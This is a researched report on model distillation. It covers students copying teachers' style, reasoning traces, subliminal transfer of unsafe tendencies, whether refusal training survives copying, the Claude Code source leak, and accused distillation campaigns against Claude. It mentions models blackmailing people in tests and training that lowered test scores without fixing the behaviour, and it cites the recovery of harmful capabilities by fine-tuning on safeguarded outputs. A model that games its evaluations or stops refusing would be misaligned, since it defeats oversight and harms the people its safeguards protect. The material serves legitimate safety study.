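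A score from 1 to 10 holds at most 3.3 bits of information, so most of what the student learns has to come from its own attempts. The copier also has to pay for each new grade, while it can reuse a task with an automatic test without asking the teacher again. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as graders on a large scale. He argues that it would cost too much and that such graders give unreliable scores.

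### In 2023, students mostly learned style

Gudibande and colleagues trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. The results looked excellent at first, because crowd workers who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

But on tests with known answers, covering general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than before, and in some cases worse. More training data did not help. The students had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, which raters without expert knowledge could mistake for correct ones. Asked about a technique in reinforcement learning, one student wrote an answer with an introduction and a tidy list, much like ChatGPT's, but everything in the answer was wrong.

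A student trained on the 6,000 narrow examples did much better, coming close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of the same kind. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying one ability was feasible, but that matching ChatGPT in general would take an enormous data set or a better *base model*, the model a developer has after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

Their result is a reason to be careful with newer claims that rest on ratings. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its answers were mistaken for the teacher's. Their 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat, according to scores from GPT-4o. The method may well be an improvement, since it beat ordinary training on text, but a student trained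 this way could also get such scores by copying its teacher's style.

### Reasoning traces gave much larger gains

In early 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, along with smaller models trained on its output. The s1 study appeared at about the same time. Muennighoff and colleagues list scores on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems in mathematics), MATH500 (500 somewhat easier ones) and GPQA Diamond (198 science questions at PhD level):

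| Model | Examples from the teacher | AIME | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, trained on Gemini's traces | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the second student's teacher | | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |

s1 solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, up from 8. The team raised this to 17 by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning too early. Gemini itself solved 18. Thirty problems is a small test, but s1 also improved on MATH500.

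These results conflict less with the 2023 findings than they seem to. The new students started from a far stronger model and learned from full reasoning traces. They were also tested on the kind of problem they had trained on, where Gudibande and colleagues had already found that imitation worked. With Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the baseline, the R1 student closed 86% of the gap to its teacher on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge.

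Two sources disagree about how DeepSeek trained its students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) states in a note that the method used R1's probabilities. Muennighoff and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning on examples alone, which fits better with the 800,000 written examples that both sources mention. If DeepSeek used only the examples, an outsider with the same text could have trained the same student.

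*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured how much a model gains when its training data includes reasoning traces as well as final answers. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 3.4% on grade-school arithmetic problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% with traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. On harder mathematics, adding traces raised the score only from 11.3% to between 12.1% and 16.3%. The arithmetic result probably exaggerates the gain in ability, because the model scored below 1% before any training, which suggests that it was failing to give answers in the expected form.

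### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared 11 teachers and 5 students in every combination. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 mathematics problems, and each student trained on each set of solutions. These are some of the average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Teacher (parameters) | Teacher's own score | Qwen-3-14B as student | Qwen-2.5-7B as student | LLaMA-3.1-8B as student |
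|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 | 28.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (120 billion) | 88.3 | 66.7 | 40.7 | 15.2 |
| QwQ-32B (32 billion) | 85.2 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking (4 billion) | 87.3 | 76.8 | 51.8 | 28.2 |

A teacher with 4 billion parameters did about as well as one with 671 billion. The choice of student mattered more. After training on R1's solutions, a Qwen model scored 47.3 and a LLaMA model of similar size scored 28.1. The study suggests that a student learns most from text whose tokens it gives a low probability but still ranks near the top of its predictions. Solutions from an unfamiliar family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, often contain tokens that the student ranks too low.

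Coding agents show the same unevenness. *SERA* (2026) reports that the open model GLM-4.5-Air was a much better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two fix software bugs about equally well. GLM's reasoning traces were longer and more elaborate, and removing them made the student significantly worse. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), training on successful transcripts from OpenAI's o3-mini made a student worse because of how they were formatted. The teacher often put its reasoning in one message and its command in the next, so the student learned to write messages containing only reasoning and stopped issuing commands. Joining the two messages solved the problem.

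A student can also learn badly because the transcripts show only the situations the teacher got into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has no example to follow. In *on-policy distillation*, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token the student wrote. *SWE-OPD* (2026) compared the two approaches on a 9-billion-parameter coding model that initially fixed 57.9% of the bugs in a standard test. Training on a larger model's transcripts lowered this by 3.1 points, while matching the larger model's probabilities on the student's own attempts raised it by 2.6. The comparison somewhat understates how well transcripts can work, because the training data included the teacher's failures, which a careful copier would remove. However, on-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders usually can't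 get.

Some of a teacher's performance may come from its scaffold, the software around the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained a student on traces from an equally large teacher with a scaffold. On puzzles, the student stayed close to its starting level and well below the teacher, whether it trained on 1,000 traces or 20,000.

### What the student must already have

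The s1 model succeeded with 1,000 training examples, almost half of them wrong, which suggests that it did not learn much new mathematics from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights, and that the examples brought it out. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the selected 1,000, which also fits this explanation.

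This can't be the whole explanation, since the R1 student did much better with 800 times as many examples. But R1 was also a stronger teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether 1,000 well-chosen examples could achieve the same result.

The student also needs to be large enough. Epoch AI compares students of four sizes, all trained on R1's output:

| Student's parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
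|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH, the easier mathematics benchmark, but scored nearly two-thirds lower than its teacher on AIME and less than half as high on GPQA. A copier who checked only the MATH scores would greatly overestimate the copy. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

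Fine-tuning is cheap compared with the training that comes before and after it. The copier needs a good base model, which takes an expensive pretraining run unless someone has published one. After fine-tuning, the copier also needs reinforcement learning, which adds much of a current model's ability. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, writes from experience at the AI company Zyphra that distilled data mostly serves as a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the new model's own attempts. The copier has to generate those attempts with its own chips. Lambert agrees, and thinks distillation has become less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, but he still expects it to help a company enter a field where its models are weak.

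Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It calls the evidence patchy. The savings look far larger when measured on one or two tests than across many, partly because a student model can do well on tests that resemble its training data and poorly on others.

### The answers are too small to contain the weights

A rough calculation shows that large-scale distillation does not copy a model's weights. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens has 2¹⁷ entries, so each token of text can hold at most 17 bits of information. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges between Claude and accounts it attributed to three companies. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the companies collected 32 billion tokens, which hold at most

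32 billion × 17 / 8 = 68 billion bytes

or 68 gigabytes (GB). A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 GB. Those are illustrative numbers, since Anthropic does not publish the size of its models. But if the weights can't be compressed to less than a tenth of their size, the answers could not determine them.

The result depends heavily on the length of the answers. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the two larger campaigns. At 17 bits per token, these could hold about 320 to 850 GB. Anthropic has since reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, these could hold 3,200 GB, so the simple limit no longer rules anything out.

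However, 17 bits per token is much too high, because most tokens are easy to predict. After "Tuesday, 4 March", the year adds almost no information. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave it, and the average surprisal measures how much new information the student gets. In their comparison of teachers, Yang and colleagues report averages for one student equivalent to 0.8 to 2 bits per token. At that rate, 32 billion tokens hold 3 to 8 GB, and even the campaign of 151 million exchanges holds about 150 to 370 GB. Some of this information only reflects randomness in the teacher's choice of words. Other kinds of text may be harder to predict than solutions to mathematics problems, so the lower limits are approximate too.

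Abilities can still transfer despite this limit. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, or at most 8.5 GB, while R1's 671 billion weights would take up 671 GB at 8 bits each. The student closed most of the gap in competition mathematics with text barely more than 1% of that size because it already had knowledge of language and mathematics. The limit does constrain new knowledge. A student can learn an obscure fact that it has never seen and can't work out only if some answer contains it. This may be one reason why, as Epoch AI notes, small distilled models often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

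### Traits that come along unnoticed

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student can pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher a preference for a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the animal, then trained a student on the numbers, and the student came to prefer the same animal.

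The effect seemed to require that the teacher and student start from the same base model, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes why. Training the teacher to have a preference moves its weights slightly away from the base model's. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match the teacher's output, on any subject, tends to move in a similar direction. The same adjustment to a student with different starting weights would usually have a different result.

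Later tests mostly support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between an OLMo model and a Qwen model, in either direction. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials on small models and found some transfer between different ones, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, typically by 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and saw their pretraining data in a different order, only 19% did, and the typical increase was under one point, though a few students still shifted by a large amount.

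An outside company does not have Claude's base model, so preferences hidden in numbers should be a minor concern for the students it trains. Ordinary answers are a greater concern. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of the same Qwen model, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a goal. They had both versions answer the same science and mathematics questions and kept only the correct answers. They then trained separate students, with other base models, on each set and tested them in the role of managers who had to choose between an objective and someone's safety.

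One student chose the safer option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher, and 31% after learning from the other. A second student chose it 52% and 28% of the time. Much of the effect came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different words. Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the difference by 64% for one student and 28% for the other, compared with leaving out random tokens. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and one student barely changed.

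*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports similar results for agents that use tools. Unsafe behavior rose by 34 points in one setting and 20 in another, even though the researchers had filtered the training data. However, results varied a lot between repeated runs. A company that inspects its training data for harmful content could therefore miss a tendency that shows up only when it tests the student.

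### Do safeguards transfer?

Anthropic states that its safeguards do not transfer to a distilled copy. This is necessarily true of filters and account checks, because they are not part of the model. Whether refusal training transfers is an open question, because it changes how the model itself answers.

Independent research has found mixed results. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with ordinary instruction-trained models. The students gave toxic answers to harmless prompts slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But they protected private information better. In one test designed to extract it, they leaked it in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the instruction-trained models.

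Developers can train a student model to copy its teacher's refusals if they try. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites several projects that did this, along with others in which a student trained on a well-behaved teacher's text turned out less safe. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that students remain less safe than their teachers even when they are trained on the teachers' reasoning about safety. A company that wants to copy Claude's coding ability has little reason to collect Claude's refusals, so the student it trains would probably learn few of them.

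Students in the "Imprinting" study showed no consistent change in how often they refused harmful requests, but this does not settle the matter, because their teachers did not differ much in this respect and so left little difference to inherit. For now, it is reasonable to accept Anthropic's statement as a description of what usually happens when a copier makes no effort to keep the safeguards. However, Tang and Yen found that some of a teacher's good or bad behavior does carry over.

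### Can dangerous abilities transfer through harmless answers?

Anthropic has published no figures for its other claim, that dangerous abilities can grow in a distilled model even if the answers it was trained on contain little about them. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a protected model's harmless answers could close about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model in one dangerous ability. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, so this is not independent confirmation.

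Research on harmless subjects suggests that training on answers in some fields can improve a student in others. Tang and Yen trained their students only on science, technology and mathematics, yet those with Qwen teachers also improved on thousands of questions from other fields. A student that reasons better can make more use of what its base model already knows, including things the teacher never mentioned. Gudibande and colleagues found no such spread in 2023, but their students had weaker base models and learned from finished answers instead of reasoning. How much a dangerous ability grows may therefore depend as much on what the student learned in pretraining as on what the teacher's filters let through.

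## Which documents, tests and tools help others rebuild an AI system?

A student model learns from its teacher's answers, but a company that wants to rebuild a rival's AI product may have other material to work from. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code has a system prompt, tools and a lot of ordinary software around the model. The developer also has the tasks and graders it used in training, and often a document about how the model should behave. Each of these specifies part of what the product does, though none contains the weights.

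### Graders as test suites

Coding agents use test suites to check whether a program is correct, and reinforcement learning uses graders to check whether a model's answers are correct. Anyone who obtains a good grader therefore obtains much of the training objective.

For open-ended work, the grader is often a language model that judges whether an answer meets each criterion in a weighted *rubric*. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives a formula for turning these judgments into a reward. Write wⱼ for the weight of criterion j, and let zⱼ be 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise:

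reward = Σ wⱼzⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a model has to tell a customer when an invoice dated 03/04/2025 is due. The rubric gives 5 points for the right due date, 3 for explaining how the model read the ambiguous date and 2 for politeness, and it deducts 4 for inventing a late fee. A polite answer that gives the right due date but invents a fee and doesn't explain how the model read the date earns (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3. Without the fee it would earn 0.7. If the rubric had only the first criterion, the reward would be 1 or 0, like the result of a single test.

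Partial credit helps a copier with a weak model. In one common training method, the model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between the scores. If every attempt scores 0, the model learns nothing, but a rubric that gives partial credit can still rank bad answers.

Rubrics can also define working software. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes training a model to build web pages from a list of requirements such as "a click opens this panel". The same list defines the task, determines the reward and shows which part of the page failed. It doesn't prescribe particular code, so someone who obtained the list could train a model to meet it in a different way.

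A copier can use a grader to measure how accurately a model does the task, but not how closely it matches the original system. Two companies that trained on the invoice rubric would both get models that state the due date, but the models could differ in everything the rubric does not score. If the rubric did not penalize invented fees, both models might learn to invent them.

### Training tasks, rubrics and benchmarks

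Some training tasks come with a grader that scores answers automatically. Someone rebuilding an AI system can use a collection of these tasks to train a model without querying the original, but still has to work out which tasks to use at which stage of training.

Rubrics are fairly easy to make where good reference answers exist. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medical and scientific data sets. They trained smaller models with these rubrics and released both collections. A secret rubric is probably worth most in fields where nobody has published good answers and the criteria record what experts learned from experience.

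The copier also needs a model that can apply the rubric reliably, which may be why DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, had Claude do its grading. But the student can sometimes grade itself. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on hard medical questions from a model that scored its own answers against the rubrics of OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark.

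A public benchmark can therefore become a training objective, but it usually covers only a sample of what a product does. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published 596 prompts that test 225 clauses of OpenAI's rules for its models. Each prompt has a short rubric, and GPT-5 Thinking scores every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. An answer counts as compliant if its median score is at least 6. A copier could reproduce this grader with another strong model and write more prompts in the same style. But the published prompts cover only text and mostly simple, everyday requests, so they reveal little about how to train a model to handle long tasks or resist determined attackers.

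### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A *system prompt* is text that a developer places before the user's messages to give the model its role and instructions. Anyone who obtains it can paste it into another model, but that model lacks the training that made the original follow it well. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, gave a small Qwen model a system prompt that summarized Anthropic's principles for Claude. The prompt helped against attacks in a single short message. The protection faded as they put more text between the prompt and the attack, and eventually the model did worse than it had with no system prompt.

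*Tool definitions* tell the model what each tool does and how to call it, for example that a search tool takes a phrase and a folder. They let an outsider build compatible tools, but they don't give a model the skill to use them, which depends partly on training. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better with Anthropic's agent software than with a general scaffold. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, also improved with Anthropic's software, by 10.6% and 8.6%. This may be because their developers trained them to work with it, though the comparison used only ten scenarios.

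Many developers call the scaffold a *harness*, and estimates of how much it matters vary widely:

- *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds, on a test of fixing software bugs. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was only 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it combines two models.
- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of 0 to 8 points when the model stayed the same, but up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task.
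- *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it moved from a scaffold for software work to a general-purpose one.

These results are compatible if an unsuitable scaffold seriously hurts performance but good scaffolds perform about equally well. A company that already has a good scaffold would then gain little accuracy from a rival's, though it might learn how to cut costs. A copied scaffold also may not suit the copier's model. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on scientific tasks, and neither scaffold was consistently better.

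Companies can also start from scaffolds that others have published. For example, Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026).

### The Claude Code exposure

On 31 March 2026, outsiders obtained the source code of Claude Code, one of the most popular scaffolds, because Anthropic had included a *source map* in version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry of software packages. Programmers use such maps when debugging to trace scrambled code back to the readable original. Customers already had the scrambled program on their computers, and the map let them read it. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the startup Solayer Labs, had posted a download link by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026).

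The map revealed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the code included the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic that runs them. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) adds system prompts and switches for unreleased features. The files did not include Claude's weights. Anthropic said they contained no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed human error in packaging. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) notes that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

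A rewrite appeared within hours of the exposure. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), Sigrid Jin, a heavy user of Claude Code, describes waking at 4 a.m. to many messages about the exposed code, porting the core features to Python with agents running on OpenAI's Codex, and publishing the result before sunrise. Jin calls it a clean-room rewrite, but the work began with reading the exposed code, so it lacked the separation that Compaq and Phoenix had maintained.

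The early port could list the original's commands and tools, but Jin acknowledged that it had fewer working parts and could not yet replace Claude Code. A version in another language, Rust, later became the main one. Reproducing the design in outline was therefore quick, but turning that outline into a usable product took longer, even with the original code at hand.

Users of the rewrite still needed someone else's model. The later instructions in UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* require an API key from Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider, and don't support logging in with a Claude subscription. Users with an Anthropic key still paid Anthropic for the model. But the rewrite also made it easy to switch to a competitor's model without changing how they worked, which may be the larger commercial risk.

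Anthropic had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of its leaked AI coding tool removed from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*, but the rewrite stayed up.

Commentators disagreed about how much the company had lost. Krell, a commentator quoted in CPO Magazine, called the model "swappable" and said the knowledge that transfers is how to coordinate agents. The benchmark results support this only in part, because changing the model can affect the score far more than switching between two good scaffolds. In the bug-fixing test, one scaffold's score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

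Later copying is also hard to trace to the exposure. *Harness Engineering* (2026) finds that Codex now accepts Claude Code's plugin format and its names for *hooks*, the points at which a user's own commands can run. Customers need to know the format and names to write plugins, so OpenAI could have adopted them without seeing any leaked code.

### Can a behavior document train another model?

OpenAI and Anthropic have given away the documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) both announce a CC0 license, which lets anyone use the text for any purpose. The Model Spec contains firm rules, adjustable defaults, worked examples and an order of priority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" because it leaves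 out how the models are trained and how the product is monitored.

Anthropic's document leaked through ordinary queries before the company published it. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in its system prompt. Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirmed that the company had used the text in training. The published version has over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times as many as the model's published system prompt.

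The constitution can also be used to produce training data and rank answers. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses it for both, so anyone with a capable model can do something similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for one data set. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and had Claude invent people who ask for advice on difficult ethical problems. Claude drafted answers, then rewrote each one with the relevant section in view. Training on the results cut harmful choices in a set of simulated dilemmas from 22% to about 1%. The rate was 19% when the rewriting step was left out, so the document was of little use without a model that could apply it well.

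Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether this works on other companies' models. They had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on the constitution. The text used for training did not mention Claude or Anthropic. They then trained *adapters*, small sets of extra weights, for Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Nemotron models of up to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they made a second set of adapters from a handbook that covered careful work but contained no ethical principles.

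The Qwen model became about 15 percentage points better at resisting attacks spread over several messages, and about 30 points better when the researchers subtracted the effects of the comparison adapter. It also almost stopped leaking embarrassing information in simulated office tasks. But the subtracted version refused harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often and did worse at coding and tool use. The effects on the other models were generally smaller and less consistent.

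This is good evidence that a public document can help produce similar conduct in another model, but Claude's training may have contributed too. The constitution's scenarios constantly called for good ethical judgment, while the comparison handbook gave Claude few occasions to show it. A model that had never trained on the constitution might write worse examples from the same text. Having an unrelated model write the data would test this. *Thomson* (2026) partly does this by having three open models rewrite answers to fit a public constitution, alongside revisions by human experts.

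Documents can also supply the principle behind a system's answers. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model, each on documents about a different specification, and then trained both on the same conversations expressing preferences for certain cheeses. One specification explained those preferences by affordability and the other by support for America. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American political positions. A copier who saw only the cheese conversations could not have known which principle to teach.

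The same researchers wrote a specification about accepting shutdown and replacement. Training Qwen3-32B on documents about this specification, and then on example conversations, reduced its rate of harmful actions in simulated office tasks from 54% to 7%. Neither kind of training alone reduced the rate nearly as much. However, with enough example conversations that included reasoning, adding the documents no longer helped this model.

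Smaller projects offer similar evidence. *Open Character Training* (2025) trained handwritten constitutions into Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and *Side Effects of Character Training* finds that most models trained this way adopt the intended values. But the starting model matters. Interconnects reports that Qwen's personality is harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's. Later training can also undo the effect. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that models trained on a constitution still learned to break its rules when they were rewarded for it.

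None of these experiments measured fidelity, and a behavior document probably can't provide much of it. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 queries that set one principle against another. They found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the specification, and models from different companies resolved the conflicts differently. Even OpenAI's models comply with the Model Spec in only 72% to 89% of Guo and Wolfe's tests, although the older models predate some of its rules.

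### Which of these should a developer publish?

OpenAI argues that a public specification lets people tell whether a behavior is intended or a mistake, and gives them something specific to criticize. Kutasov and colleagues hope that other leading developers will use their training methods. If a rival copies Claude's refusal to blackmail people, the public benefits and Anthropic loses little.

The case for secrecy is stronger for software and training material. Roy Paz of LayerX Security told Nolan that the exposed Claude Code files could reveal internal interfaces and processes, which might help skilled attackers get around safeguards. However, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that comparisons between agents mean little unless developers disclose their scaffolds. A developer can largely address this concern by running benchmarks with a public scaffold and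 keeping its commercial one private.

Another drawback of publishing tests is that developers can train for them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios much like those in their own test lowered the measured rate of misconduct without improving behavior on a broader set of checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A published test therefore works best alongside tests that an independent examiner keeps private.

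On this evidence, a reasonable order runs from the things most worth publishing to those with the best case for secrecy:

| Artifact | Help to a copier | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior documents | Low for abilities, moderate for conduct | High: people can compare the model with its developer's promises |
| System prompts | Low | High: users can see instructions given on their behalf or against their interests |
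| Benchmarks with rubrics | Moderate, since they can supply rewards | High, if some tests stay hidden |
| Tool definitions | Low to moderate | Moderate: others can build compatible tools |
| Scaffold code | Moderate, mainly in saved engineering time | Moderate: outsiders can find flaws and repeat benchmark runs |
| Training tasks with scoring | High | Moderate: researchers could find tasks that reward cheating |
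| Graders used in training | High, especially where expertise is scarce | Moderate to high: they show what the developer actually rewards |

System prompts rank high because some promises can't be checked without them. OpenAI, for instance, commits never to use system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. Training graders are the hardest case, since they would help both competitors and anyone checking whether a developer rewards the behavior it advertises. An independent auditor could examine the graders in confidence, which would provide much of that check without revealing them to competitors.

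## How large are the distillation campaigns, and what did they gain?

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for five Chinese companies it accuses of illicit distillation, totaling about 190 million exchanges with Claude, compared with 16 million for three companies in February. Each exchange is presumably one request and Claude's reply. At list prices, the 190 million replies would have cost between about $10 million and $120 million, depending on their length, while the leading American developers spend billions on training. It is much less certain how far the replies improved the companies' own models, because only those companies know what they trained on.

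### What the accusers have disclosed

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees get around its access restrictions, and that those employees had written code to collect answers automatically, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

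The same month, Google disclosed a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning traces. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google traced the attempts it blocked during 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state-backed hackers.

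Anthropic has published far more detail. In February, Anthropic attributed its 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of using 25,000 more, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported. The dates in that letter come from *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). The longest list is in the misuse report that Anthropic released on 10 September:

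| Disclosed in 2026 | Company | Period covered | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | |
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
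| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added. If both are right, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, at more than 2 million a day. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

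DeepSeek's figures changed even more. At its July rate, it would have reached its February total in about four hours. But without the dates covered by the February total, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the increase was growth and how much was better detection.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. It extends the accusation to cover the use of answers from GPT, Gemini and Grok, and it also accuses another company, StepFun. The agencies give the total only as "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests".

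### What the companies wanted from Claude

In February, the main targets were coding, tool use and working through long tasks. Moonshot also targeted image recognition and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics and answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

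By the summer, the companies were concentrating on reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to fine-tune three generations of its Qwen models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu collected traces too.

Many of the exchanges did not produce a new training example. Anthropic counted more than 3 million exchanges from Zhipu over ten days in June, and most of them cleaned up material Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also used Claude to score training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. Alibaba used Claude for engineering work, including building reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic does not break its totals down by purpose, so they are a poor measure of how much text ended up in training.

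Some companies got their prompts from their own customers. Lambert observes that good prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to get, and paying customers supply realistic ones every day. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as the work of its own model, Kimi. Moonshot kept at least some of these exchanges for training. DeepSeek did the same with requests from some people who used its models through coding tools, and some of those requests exposed working credentials for a Russian government database.

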